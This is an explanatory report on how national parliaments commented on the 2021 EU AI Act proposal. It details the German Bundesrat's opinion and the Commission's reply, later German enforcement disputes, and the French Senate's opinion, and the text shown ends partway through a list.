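# National parliaments' opinions on the 2021 EU AI Act proposal and their rapporteurs

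## How national parliaments comment on EU proposals, and which ones answered the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' ministers sit, then negotiated the text and adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) dates to 13 June 2024.

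National parliaments have no vote on an EU law of this kind, but they may comment on the draft. Between June 2021 and April 2023, seven parliamentary chambers from six countries sent the European Parliament texts on the AI proposal. They wrote mainly about which systems the law should treat as risky, how far the police may use facial recognition, and who should enforce the rules. In several chambers, a rapporteur did the preparatory work. A committee appoints this member to study a text, draft the committee's position and present it to colleagues.

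A chamber can object formally on one narrow ground, write to the Commission about anything it likes, or work through its own government.

### The formal objection

National parliaments can formally object to an EU proposal on the narrow ground of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. *Protocol (No 2)* (2016), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the procedure. The Commission must send each draft law to the national parliaments at the same time as to the European Parliament and the Council. Any chamber then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, which must explain why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Complaints that the draft is badly written, too weak or too expensive do not count. The procedure covers only fields in which the EU shares its powers with the member states.

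Each national parliament has two votes. A parliament with a single chamber, like Portugal's, casts both. Where there are two chambers, as in Germany or France, each has one. Twenty-seven parliaments therefore hold 54 votes, and the consequences depend on how many of them stand behind the objections:

- At one third, or 18 votes, the Commission must review the draft. It may then keep, amend or withdraw it, but has to give reasons. This is the "yellow card".
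- For drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice under Article 76 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a quarter is enough. A quarter of 54 is 13.5, so in practice the threshold is 14 votes.
- At a simple majority, 28 votes, the "orange card" applies to ordinary legislation. If the Commission keeps its draft after the review, it must justify itself to the European Parliament and the Council. Either of them can then stop the draft on subsidiarity grounds, the Council with 55% of its members and the Parliament with a majority of the votes cast.

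The higher threshold of 18 applied to the AI proposal, even though it contained rules for the police, because the Commission based it on Articles 16 and 114 of the same treaty, which deal with data protection and the internal market.

National parliaments have shown only three yellow cards and no orange cards, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. The first yellow card, in 2012, concerned a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission found no breach of subsidiarity but withdrew the proposal because it lacked political support. It kept the other two proposals, on a European Public Prosecutor's Office in 2013 and on posted workers in 2016, although 14 chambers from 11 countries had objected to the posted workers proposal. A yellow card therefore obliges the Commission only to review its proposal and explain its decision.

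### The political dialogue

The second channel, the political dialogue, is much looser. The Commission opened it in 2006 as an informal exchange, and the treaties do not mention it. A chamber may comment on any aspect of a proposal, on a policy paper, or on a subject of its own choosing, with no deadline. The Commission replies in writing, which it aims to do within three months according to its *Relations with national parliaments*, and publishes both letters.

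It is harder to say what a chamber gains from this. Kreilinger (2023), in *National Parliaments and the Commission*, an analysis for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, notes that the dialogue gives parliaments no power to force a review. It also tends to stop after one round, since chambers rarely answer the Commission's reply. The Commission does undertake to pass the points on to its departments and, for draft laws, to the officials who negotiate with the European Parliament and the Council. A good argument can reach negotiators this way, though outsiders will struggle to trace it. Parliaments have nonetheless submitted more than 8,000 opinions in two decades, according to The Brussels Times' *EU executive marks 20 years of dialogue with member states' parliaments*.

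As part of the dialogue, commissioners also visit parliaments and attend joint meetings of their committees. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, took part in one such meeting on 8 November 2021, which dealt with artificial intelligence and the EU's digital plans.

### Working through the government

Governments vote in the Council, so a parliament that can steer its own minister may have more influence that way than by writing to Brussels. Some parliaments give the minister a mandate before the Council negotiates, which is constitutionally binding in some countries and only politically binding in others. Parliaments without that power can question the minister afterwards, but by then the Council may have made a decision that is hard to undo.

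The routes can conflict. Kreilinger reports that the Swedish parliament hesitates to use the political dialogue because Sweden might end up with two positions in Brussels, the government's and the parliament's. Other chambers combine the routes. Both Czech chambers endorsed their government's position on the AI proposal in the same resolutions in which they addressed the Commission. The Polish Senate's committee had the draft national position from 6 August 2021, two months before it adopted its own opinion.

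### What a rapporteur does, and why some texts name none

The Czech Chamber of Deputies left the clearest record of its work. Its committee on European affairs received the first documents on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission presented the proposal, and first discussed it on 21 May. The government's preliminary positions arrived at the end of May, and the Czech translation on 2 June. On 8 June the committee heard from an official from the Government Office and another from the national standards office. The rapporteur, František Kopřiva, then gave his report, and the committee debated it and approved its opinion. The Chamber's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2021) lists Kopřiva's name under the resolution, with those of the chair, Ondřej Benešík, and a member who certified the record. Benešík wrote to the President of the Commission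 on 10 June.

Other chambers do not print a rapporteur's name. The Czech Senate's *254th Resolution of the Senate* (2021) is an act of the whole house, so the Senate's president, Miloš Vystrčil, signed it, together with a senator who verified the text. Bogdan Klich signed the Polish Senate's *Opinia Komisji Spraw Zagranicznych i Unii Europejskiej* (2021) on behalf of the committee he chaired. In the German Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, the states vote on a text prepared by committees, and the printed decision is attributed to the chamber as a whole. A missing name therefore reflects a chamber's rules and gives little indication of who drafted the text, and a signatory may not have written any of it.

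These national rapporteurs are also easy to confuse with the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who negotiated the law itself. A national rapporteur only prepares a chamber's comment on the proposal.

### The seven contributions

The table is based on the European Parliament's page *COM(2021)0206*, where the Parliament records what national chambers sent it about the proposal. The dates show when the Parliament received each text. The last column gives the votes each chamber would have had in a subsidiarity check.

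| Chamber | Received | Rapporteur or signatory | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Chamber of Deputies | 11 June 2021 | František Kopřiva, rapporteur | 1 |
| Portuguese Parliament | 23 July 2021 | No individual on the Council's cover note | 2 |
| Czech Senate | 28 July 2021 | Miloš Vystrčil, president of the Senate, signatory | 1 |
| German Bundesrat | 29 September 2021 | No individual; decision of the chamber | 1 |
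| Polish Senate | 11 October 2021 | Bogdan Klich, committee chair, signatory | 1 |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | 22 April 2022 | Joint text of the committees on transport and on economic activities | 1 |
| French Senate | 3 April 2023 | André Gattolin, Catherine Morin-Desailly, Cyril Pellevat and Elsa Schalck, rapporteurs | 1 |

The seven chambers had eight votes between them. If all of them had objected on subsidiarity grounds, they would still have been ten votes short of a yellow card. They would only have reached the lower threshold of at least four reasoned opinions worth seven votes, at which the Commission promises a single combined reply.

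None of them objected in that way. The European Parliament files all seven texts under "Contributions", the word it uses for submissions that raise no concerns about subsidiarity, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). The same report shows that none of the 16 reasoned opinions of 2021 concerned the AI proposal. Nine were about the "Fit for 55" climate package, three about the European Health Union, two about migration, one about minimum wages and one about value-added tax. The timing also suggests that the later texts were not reasoned opinions. Four of the seven reached the Parliament after 28 July 2021, eight weeks after the Czech translation arrived in Prague on 2 June.

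The Council circulated both the Czech deputies' text and the Portuguese one under its standard heading for such documents, "Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality", so the heading does not show that a parliament objected. In the Czech Chamber of Deputies' *Resolution No. 471* (2021), the committee agrees with the proposal and tells its chair to forward the resolution "in the framework of the Political Dialogue".

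The Parliament's list of national scrutiny of the proposal is incomplete. It lacks a Dutch text, the opinion of the French National Assembly and a resolution of 16 September 2021 by the European affairs committee of the National Council of the Slovak Republic. The Slovak committee took note of the AI proposal and a preliminary position on it, along with several other EU documents, so its text belongs mainly to the domestic route. Such gaps are normal, because each chamber chooses where to send its texts and the EU institutions do not all receive the same ones. IPEX, the website where national parliaments publish their scrutiny of EU proposals, is the fuller archive. It has the Slovak resolution and the English version of the Italian text, and the Council's cover note on the Portuguese opinion refers readers to it for translations.

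The AI proposal attracted moderate interest by the standards of 2021. It is not on the European Commission's list of the initiatives that drew the most comment, all of which had at least six opinions. The Digital Services Act, on online platforms, drew ten and the directive on minimum wages nine. The Commission counted 360 opinions that year, of which 16 (4.4%) were reasoned opinions. The European Parliament counted 24 reasoned opinions, because it counts an objection to several proposals once for each proposal.

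The seven chambers that commented on the AI proposal were all among the twelve that sent the most opinions in 2021, so they were not a representative sample of Europe's parliaments. The ten most active chambers sent 79% of all opinions that year, while eight of the 39, including the German Bundestag, sent none. Which chambers commented probably depended partly on which had the staff and the habit of writing to Brussels, so the others' silence is poor evidence that they were content with the draft.

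The seven also responded at different times. The Czech deputies did so within two months of the proposal, before the Council had got far with its own version. The French Senate's text came nearly two years after the proposal. The Council had settled its negotiating position in December 2022, so the senators were commenting on legislation that had already changed a lot from the Commission's draft.

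### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The opinions make sense only when read against the 2021 proposal, which differs in many places from the law now in force but has the same basic design. Both versions sort AI by risk. They ban a few uses outright, put heavy duties on high-risk systems, require openness about things like chatbots, and leave most other AI alone. Companies may sell a high-risk system, and organisations may use it, only if it meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A conformity assessment checks that the system meets these requirements before it is sold. The provider carries out the assessment alone, or a notified body does it, which is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for the purpose.

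A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice together with democratic processes.

The comparison below uses the version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, live or from recordings. General-purpose AI is AI that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

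| Subject | 2021 proposal | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software built with a technique from Annex I (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics) that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The Commission could update the list of techniques (Articles 3 and 4). | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce such outputs, and that may adapt after deployment. No list of techniques (Article 3). |
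| High-risk list | Eight areas in Annex III. The Commission could add uses within them (Articles 6 and 7). | The same eight areas, with additions such as emotion recognition, the pricing of life and health insurance, and systems meant to influence votes. The Commission can add uses and remove them. |
| Exemptions from the list | No general exemption. A small provider's own credit-scoring system fell outside the list. | A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people never escapes (Article 6(3)). |
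| Banned practices | Harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions (Article 5). | Wider versions of these bans, with social scoring now off limits to companies too. New bans on predicting crime from profiling alone, on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases, on inferring emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and on sorting people biometrically by traits such as race or religion. |
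| Remote biometric identification | Police could use it live to find victims, avert an imminent threat or terrorist attack, or trace suspects in crimes carrying at least three years in prison, with prior authorisation except in urgent cases. Use on recordings was high-risk but needed no authorisation. | The same three purposes, more tightly drawn, with a closed list of crimes carrying at least four years. In urgent cases police must request authorisation within 24 hours. A search of recordings for a known suspect needs authorisation within 48 hours at the latest (Articles 5 and 26). |
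| Conformity assessment | Providers checked Annex III systems themselves. Biometric systems needed a notified body unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards (Article 43). | Largely the same. Public bodies and some private users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain systems (Article 27). |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules. | Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most powerful models carry extra duties on testing, incidents and security (Articles 51 to 56). |
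| Supervision | National authorities, with a European AI Board of national supervisors and the EU's data protection supervisor under the Commission's chairmanship. | National authorities for most systems and the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models. One representative per member state on the AI Board, one of whom chairs it. A scientific panel and an advisory forum assist. |
| Remedies | None for the people affected. | Anyone may complain to the national authority (Article 85). People can demand an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system (Article 86). |
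| Maximum fines | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and for breaches of the data rules; €20 million or 4% for most other breaches (Article 71). | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches (Article 99). |

For both sets of fines the higher of the two amounts is the ceiling, except that the Act gives smaller companies the lower one.

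The exemption from Annex III is probably the change with the widest practical reach. The proposal classed every system for screening job applications as high-risk because the annex listed that purpose. Under the Act, a tool that only converts CVs into a common format can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk because ranking them means profiling them. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but has to record its reasons and register the system. A chamber that complained in 2021 about the breadth of the list was therefore responding to a version with almost no exemptions.

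The proposal had no counterpart to the AI Office, which does more than supervise the largest models. Its tasks include running the EU database of high-risk systems, designating facilities to test AI, and handling complaints from companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024).

The two texts also differ on when the duties begin. The proposal would have applied most of its rules two years after entry into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to a later amendment, and phased in its rules. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose AI in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products a year later.

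The Commission then proposed delaying the high-risk dates in its Digital Omnibus on AI. National chambers could comment on this proposal too. The European Union affairs committee of the Polish Senate (2026) did so on 21 April 2026, insisting that the Act's original aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights remained valid. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

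## The German Bundesrat's 84-point opinion

The Bundesrat represents Germany's sixteen states in federal and EU lawmaking. Its members are state premiers and ministers, who sit on behalf of their governments and are not elected to the chamber by voters. The state governments also run most of the country's courts and police forces, so much of the chamber's opinion on the AI proposal concerns software that its members' ministries buy and use.

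The Bundesrat (2021) adopted the opinion on 17 September 2021. Its requests are mainly addressed to the federal government, which by law must take such opinions into account. A few are addressed to the Commission, such as the request to check whether every use on the high-risk list belongs there (point 26). The Bundesrat also sent the whole opinion directly to the Commission (point 84), which made it part of the political dialogue. Point 83 mentions subsidiarity in one sentence, but this was not a formal objection.

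### The committees that did a rapporteur's work

Nine committees dealt with the proposal, and seven of them suggested wording. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2021), the committees' recommendations of 6 September, has their initials in the margin, so a reader can trace most passages to the committees that suggested them.

| Committee | Passages it proposed, by point in the final opinion |
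|---|---|
| Legal affairs | Limiting the definition to self-learning systems (part of 19); a separate class for real-time biometric identification (55); court software (56–63); keeping criminal investigation out of the law (66); no fines for public bodies (72) |
| Agriculture and consumer protection | Private biometrics and emotion recognition (21); more kinds of scoring on the high-risk list (29); outside conformity assessment (37); national choice of authorities (77); rights for affected people (79) |
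| Interior | Averages and other simple statistics (part of 19, with the cultural committee); police use (67–69, with the legal committee) |
| Economic affairs | Medical devices (30); shortage of notified bodies (38) |
| Cultural affairs | The states' powers over the media (49–53) |
| Labour and social policy | Protection of people with disabilities and their access to AI (24, 39, 41, 43) |
| Labour, transport and economic affairs jointly | A defence of the broad definition (part of 19); a warning that the high-risk class is too wide (part of 26) |

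The EU affairs committee, which led the work, and the health committee advised the Bundesrat only to take note of the proposal. If the states had followed that advice, Germany would not have been among the countries whose parliaments commented.

The chamber had 102 recommendations to consider, three of which lapsed because it had adopted an alternative. In one of these cases, it had to choose between two committees' positions. The consumer protection committee was willing to treat most health-related AI as high-risk if it could cause more than minor harm, while the economic committee feared that a blanket classification of medical software would drive small companies out of the field. The chamber sided with the economic committee. Elsewhere, the chamber included conflicting recommendations side by side in the text, sometimes under the same number.

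The Bundesrat's *Plenarprotokoll 1008* (2021) lists no reporting member for the item and only one speaker, Martin Dulig, Saxony's minister for economic affairs, labour and transport. He welcomed the proposal, warned against overregulation and spoke at length about safety and good conditions at work. He did not mention courts, police or facial recognition. The states then voted by show of hands on fourteen recommendations separately and on the rest together, and all of them passed. When they voted on leaving police use of AI to national law (point 67), the chair, Birgit Honé, asked for hands a second time before confirming the majority.

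The record does not give vote totals or show how each state voted, but Hesse published its position. The list in the Hessische Staatskanzlei's *Abstimmungsverhalten Hessens in der 1008. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2021) leaves out two of the passages on police (67 and 69) and the one on missing rights for affected people (79). These points apparently passed without Hesse's support.

### Risk classification: averages, court software and scoring

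The last entry in Annex I, the proposal's list of AI techniques, covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. In point 19, the Bundesrat argued that, read literally, this wording could classify as AI any software that computes a mean or a standard deviation or fits a line to data by linear regression, and could also cover the conventional methods of official statistics. It asked the federal government to press for deleting the words "statistical approaches" and for narrowing or explaining the rest of the definition. If that failed, it wanted the whole entry deleted.

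Point 19 also contains the opposite view. Its first paragraph calls the broad definition appropriate, because it reflects the debate among specialists, and unproblematic, because the label "AI" alone creates no duties. The second proposes covering only self-learning systems, because almost every computer program sorts and searches. The passage on averages comes third. The three paragraphs come from different groups of committees, and a German negotiator could have cited them for either keeping the definition or narrowing it severely.

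The example of the average is weaker than it sounds, because a statistical office could calculate averages without incurring the duties for high-risk systems, unless its software also served a purpose listed in Annex III or formed part of a regulated product. The broad definition causes practical problems only where the Annex III entry is equally broad. The legal committee argued that the entry on courts was that broad, and points 56 to 63 set out its reasoning.

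Annex III listed systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts, which is nearly all that courts do. Other entries named a particular danger, such as a system that decides who gets into a school or a job, but the entry on justice described a field of work and covered any system meant to assist in it. Any program that sorts or searches could meet the definition of AI, and it could fall under Annex III if a judge used it on a case. The Bundesrat named three applications that already support judges and prosecutors: EUREKA, web.sta and e²T. All three would have become high-risk systems, making them considerably more expensive to develop and run.

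The chamber wanted Annex III to spell out which uses in the courts are dangerous. It also proposed different treatment for different kinds of software:

- Purely administrative tools should be exempt. A recital, part of the proposal's explanatory introduction, already said so for tasks such as anonymising judgments, but the Bundesrat wanted the exemption in the annex itself. It would also have exempted registry software that extracts details from written pleadings, even if the developer had trained it on data.
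- Tools that help judges and prosecutors reach decisions should leave the high-risk class only if they contain no models trained on data and the user fully controls the results. They would fall into a new, lower class, with a duty to let the user choose among all defensible legal views.
- Systems trained on data and used for legal advice should join the high-risk list, so that lawyers and legal technology companies would face rules similar to those for the courts (point 65).

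The legal committee sought possible new restrictions as well as less regulation. In point 54, the Bundesrat suggested examining whether the law should expressly forbid handing a judge's decision to an AI system, or using systems that steer the judgment by picking one of several defensible legal opinions in advance. It feared that less common views would otherwise disappear from the courts and that case law would stop developing.

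The Bundesrat wanted Annex III to cover more uses of AI that affect consumers. The proposal already included credit scoring. In point 29, the Bundesrat asked to add the scores companies use to decide who gets health insurance, health services or a home, along with other scoring that carries a high risk of discrimination, such as customer profiles that determine who may book holiday accommodation or transport. In point 31, it asked that the Commission be able to add further uses on the grounds that they could cause serious economic harm to many consumers.

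The apparent conflict between these requests and point 26 is easier to resolve than the one among the three paragraphs of point 19. In point 26, the Bundesrat objects that the high-risk class includes applications that are hardly risky, and asks for clarification that the class covers only systems with significant harmful effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. A score that keeps someone from renting a flat could meet that test, while a program that reads the file number off a pleading would not.

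### Biometrics: strict for companies, divided over the police

In point 21, the Bundesrat warned that companies with unrestricted access to biometric identification and emotion recognition could build extensive profiles of people and use them to manipulate what they buy. It also considered emotion recognition prone to serious misjudgments, especially when used as a "digital lie detector". The proposal would only have required companies to tell people they were using such a system, which the Bundesrat considered insufficient. It asked the federal government to work for "the necessary restrictions", without saying whether these should include a ban.

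In point 55, the Bundesrat observed that Article 5 did not really prohibit police use of real-time remote biometric identification, because it permitted the technique under certain conditions. Given the dangers to the EU's values, the Bundesrat wanted a separate risk class for the technique. It also wanted any such systems allowed by law to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

In points 66 to 69, the Bundesrat objects to regulating police use of AI in this law at all. It argues that AI for criminal investigation and for preventing danger belongs in national criminal procedure and police law, because the EU has very limited powers in these fields. If the EU does regulate such uses, the Bundesrat wants separate rules that keep the police able to act quickly. It also calls for an impact assessment specifically on internal security.

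In point 69, the Bundesrat argued that high-risk status would bring conformity assessments and reporting duties for software that identifies people remotely, detects deepfakes or evaluates the reliability of evidence. It said the rules could also cover tools already in use, such as programs that find and sort images of child abuse or analyse seized computers, and that the resulting delays could endanger investigations. It also called the conditions for using facial recognition to search video surveillance for offenders excessively strict.

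A government could accept most of this together with point 55 by treating the separate risk class as a fallback in case the regulation still covered the police. Some conflict would remain, because point 55 would apply the high-risk requirements to live facial recognition, while in point 69 the Bundesrat complains about the burden those requirements place on remote biometric identification. The legal committee had supported both positions, and the chamber adopted each in a separate vote. The opinion therefore doesn't reliably show whether the states wanted tighter or looser rules for facial recognition by the police.

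### Enforcement

In point 37, the Bundesrat argued that assessment by a notified body better guarantees independence than the self-assessment planned for most Annex III systems. It said outside assessment should be the norm where there is a risk of considerable harm or fundamental rights violations, and suggested examining whether to require it more widely, mainly for high-risk systems in commercial use.

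Point 38 shows why the Bundesrat's demand for more outside checks could be difficult to meet. After the EU tightened its rules on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, there were too few notified bodies, which hurt manufacturers and patient care. The Bundesrat asked the federal government to ensure enough capacity in time. Requiring more outside checks makes the shortage more serious, and the opinion does not estimate how many additional bodies or inspectors would be needed.

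The Bundesrat was more lenient towards the state. In point 72, it asked for authorities and other public bodies, including the courts, to be exempt from the fines of up to €30 million. At a minimum, it wanted the law to make clear that "public bodies" includes the courts. The proposal already let each member state decide whether to fine its own authorities, so a general exemption would have taken that choice away from every member state.

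In point 77, by contrast, the Bundesrat argued that member states should remain free to decide which authorities supervise AI. But it said the law should provide ways for them to cooperate when a breach affects people in several countries.

In point 79, the Bundesrat criticises the proposal for giving affected people no right to intervene. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against certain automated decisions, but the Bundesrat found two gaps. The protection does not yet apply to preliminary decisions, for example when a system ranks applicants and an official makes the final choice. It also covers only the accuracy of the data, not the conclusions a system draws from them, so a person could be unable to challenge a wrong inference from correct data.

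### The Commission's reply of 20 December 2021

European Commission Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič and Internal Market Commissioner Thierry Breton answered in a five-page letter. The Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2021) deals with the main requests as follows.

| Request (point) | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Take simple statistics out of the definition (19) | It will take the concern into account, including for search and optimisation methods. It defends a list of techniques that it can update. |
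| Limit the entry on court software (56–63) | It will examine whether the high-risk class is too broad and whether justice needs clearer definitions. |
| Add scoring for housing and health insurance (29) | It will examine this. |
| Restrict private biometrics and emotion recognition (21) | It notes a wish to extend the bans. |
| Create a separate class for real-time identification (55) | No answer. |
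| Leave police use to national or separate rules (66–69) | It disagrees. |
| Make outside assessment the normal case where serious harm threatens (37) | It notes the request. The proposal would allow a switch to outside assessment if self-assessment proved inadequate. |
| Provide enough notified bodies (38) | It welcomes the call for high quality and sufficient resources, without mentioning the shortage for medical devices. |
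| Exempt public bodies from fines (72) | No answer. |
| Keep national choice of authorities (77) | It agrees that authorities must cooperate and gives that task to the AI Board. It does not address the choice itself. |
| Give affected people rights (79) | It considers existing law sufficient. |

On the police, the Commission replied that the proposal already excluded national security, that its requirements were proportionate and kept to an absolute minimum, and that an impact assessment had covered them. It defended a single law on the grounds that the same software can serve a company and a police force, and that developers would struggle if each field had its own definition of AI and safety requirements. This answers the request for separate rules fairly well, but the letter does not discuss the argument about the EU's limited powers.

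The Commission also rejected point 23, in which the Bundesrat had written that, apart from the bans, the proposal contained no substantive requirements to protect fundamental rights. The Commission said the rules for high-risk systems provided such protection because good data, for example, help to prevent discrimination. But the Bundesrat wanted an explicit duty on providers to respect fundamental rights when they design a system, while the Commission was pointing to technical duties that serve the same purpose indirectly.

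On rights for affected people, the reply cites the GDPR's safeguards for purely automated decisions, along with laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product liability. It largely repeats the rule that the Bundesrat had found too narrow, having argued in point 79 that the GDPR does not cover preliminary decisions.

The Commission's reply made some of the Bundesrat's requests sound stronger than they were, and gave the impression that the states had called for more prohibitions than they did. The Bundesrat had asked for "necessary restrictions" on private biometrics and emotion recognition, and in point 22 it had asked the federal government to examine whether the ban on social scoring could cover companies that provide essential services. The Commission summarized this as the view that the bans on social scoring and real-time identification should extend to emotion recognition and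 to private actors. It also presented the suggestion to examine a clarification about judges as a proposal for a ban.

The Commission made one concession of practical use to the courts. It agreed that systems in service for many years should not have to leave the market, and cited Article 83, which would exempt high-risk systems sold before the rules applied until their design or purpose changed significantly. This would have protected EUREKA and the other applications for a while. But the Bundesrat had also worried about developing them further, and a major update could have ended the exemption.

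### Baden-Württemberg's motion of 2025

Four years after the opinion, the states had to decide who would enforce the finished Act in Germany, and no longer wanted to do all the enforcement themselves. On 17 September 2025 Winfried Kretschmann, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, submitted a motion to the Bundesrat. In the *Antrag des Landes Baden-Württemberg* (2025), the state demanded that the federal level supervise AI components in regulated products, including medical devices, and that the federal government press for centralisation at EU level when the EU next amended its rules.

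The motion's main argument is a shortage of staff. Few specialists can assess AI in a machine or a medical device, and the sixteen states would compete for them with each other, the federal authorities and industry. The Act also requires supervisors to have deep knowledge of AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and Baden-Württemberg expected the states to be unable to prove they had it.

The health committee wanted to take medical devices and laboratory diagnostics out of the motion, according to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2025). The committee argued that a notified body had been involved in assessing every known such device with AI, and that a separate supervisor for the AI component would split up existing oversight. The interior, legal and economic committees backed the text as it stood. The Bundesrat (2025) adopted the motion on 17 October with both demands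 unchanged.

The first demand does not strictly contradict point 77, since a country that is free to choose its authorities may choose a federal one. But the states' expectations had changed. In 2021 the Bundesrat had asked for consistent definitions so that the states' own market surveillance authorities could do their work (point 82). The second demand conflicts more directly with point 77, because EU supervision would remove part of the discretion that point had defended. The consumer protection committee drafted point 77 before anyone had to recruit inspectors, whereas the motion was written by a state government that faced that task.

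The federal government did not carry out the first demand. In its answer of 23 March 2026, it said it preferred a hybrid model (Bundesregierung 2026). The Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would become the central supervisor, but authorities that already oversaw products such as machines and medical devices would also check the AI in them, so companies could keep their familiar contacts. A new centre at the agency would provide expertise to the other authorities to address the shortage of specialists. For constitutional reasons, the government saw no alternative to having the states supervise AI used by their own public bodies. It said further centralisation at EU level was worth considering case by case.

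The states kept up the argument while the implementing law was before parliament. In its opinion on the bill, the Bundesrat (2026) objected that the states' product authorities would also have to enforce some of the Act's bans and would need to build up further expertise to do so. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, passed the law on 11 June 2026. The law makes the Federal Network Agency the central body in a network of authorities, according to the industry association Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call for mediation with the Bundestag, which would have delayed the law. The law took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

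## The French Senate's opinion and resolution, and the National Assembly's opinion

Both chambers of the French parliament commented on the AI proposal in 2023, well after the German states did. Four rapporteurs drafted an opinion of more than fifty points for the Senate, the upper house, and one rapporteur drafted an opinion of fourteen points for the National Assembly, the lower house. The two opinions differed most on general-purpose AI, for which the senators wanted specific duties while the Assembly's rapporteur urged restraint.

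### The rapporteurs and the path to a resolution

Of the four senators, André Gattolin belonged to the group that supported President Emmanuel Macron, Catherine Morin-Desailly to the Centrist Union, and Cyril Pellevat and Elsa Schalck to the centre-right Les Républicains. Gattolin and Pellevat had written a January 2019 report on AI, *Intelligence artificielle : l'urgence d'une ambition européenne*, with Claude Kern and Pierre Ouzoulias. It pointed to Europe's lack of investment, and the Senate adopted a resolution on that subject in March 2019. Morin-Desailly had written reports on Europe's position in the digital economy and on internet governance.

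The European affairs committee of the Sénat (2023) adopted the four rapporteurs' opinion unanimously on 30 March 2023. Its chair, Jean-François Rapin, sent the opinion to the European Parliament and, as part of the political dialogue, to the Commission. *Rapport d'information relatif à la proposition de législation européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasons for most of the requests and reproduces the committee's debate.

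On the same day the committee put nearly the same requests into a draft resolution for the French government. The draft, Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues' *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2023), adds one important recommendation, that France put its data protection authority, the CNIL, in charge of supervising the Act. The opinion leaves this out, presumably because each member state chooses its own authorities.

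The draft then went to the Senate's law committee. According to Rapin's *Rapport d'information sur l'impact du Sénat sur l'élaboration des textes européens* (2024), a committee may examine a draft or approve it tacitly at this stage. The text became a Senate resolution on 9 May 2023. The Sénat's *Résolution européenne* (2023) presents it as the law committee's text but names no rapporteur for that committee and cites no report by it, so the committee probably did not examine the draft in any depth. The committee kept every request and changed only the wording, for instance by giving the full titles of EU laws and putting quotation marks around "métavers".

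By Rapin's later count, the EU wholly or mostly followed 11 of the 18 resolutions from that parliamentary year, including this one. This is weak evidence of influence, because on several points the senators were backing changes the Council had already made.

The Commission answered the opinion on 19 July 2023, about two weeks past its three-month target. In the same parliamentary year, the Senate received only 28.5% of the Commission's replies on time.

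### Risk classification: a more precise list with broad additions

The senators called the Commission's power to update the proposal's list of AI techniques "abusive". The Commission would make these updates through delegated acts, which under the EU treaties may only supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, and the rapporteurs considered the definition of AI essential. They wanted the law to use the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Because this definition does not depend on a list of techniques, the senators expected it to become outdated more slowly.

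The Council had already deleted the list of techniques. The Commission européenne (2023) agreed that the OECD definition was a good basis, but defended its power to update the list because technology changes quickly. It did not address the treaty argument.

The rapporteurs were more lenient about Annex III, although they acknowledged that the same objection could apply. They accepted that the Commission should be able to add high-risk uses to it, because new ones would otherwise escape the law, but wanted scientists and AI practitioners to examine each change first.

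They also wanted more precise entries, arguing that vague ones could discourage investors and lead companies to follow rules that did not apply to them. Their example was the entry on courts, which the Bundesrat had also criticised. Because it mentioned research, it could have covered legal search engines such as Doctrine and Lexbase. During France's presidency of the Council in early 2022, the member states agreed to remove the reference to research so that the entry would focus on software that predicts how courts will rule.

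At the same time, the senators asked for Annex III to include AI systems that:

- could influence or harm the rights of vulnerable people, especially children;
- could directly affect people's health;
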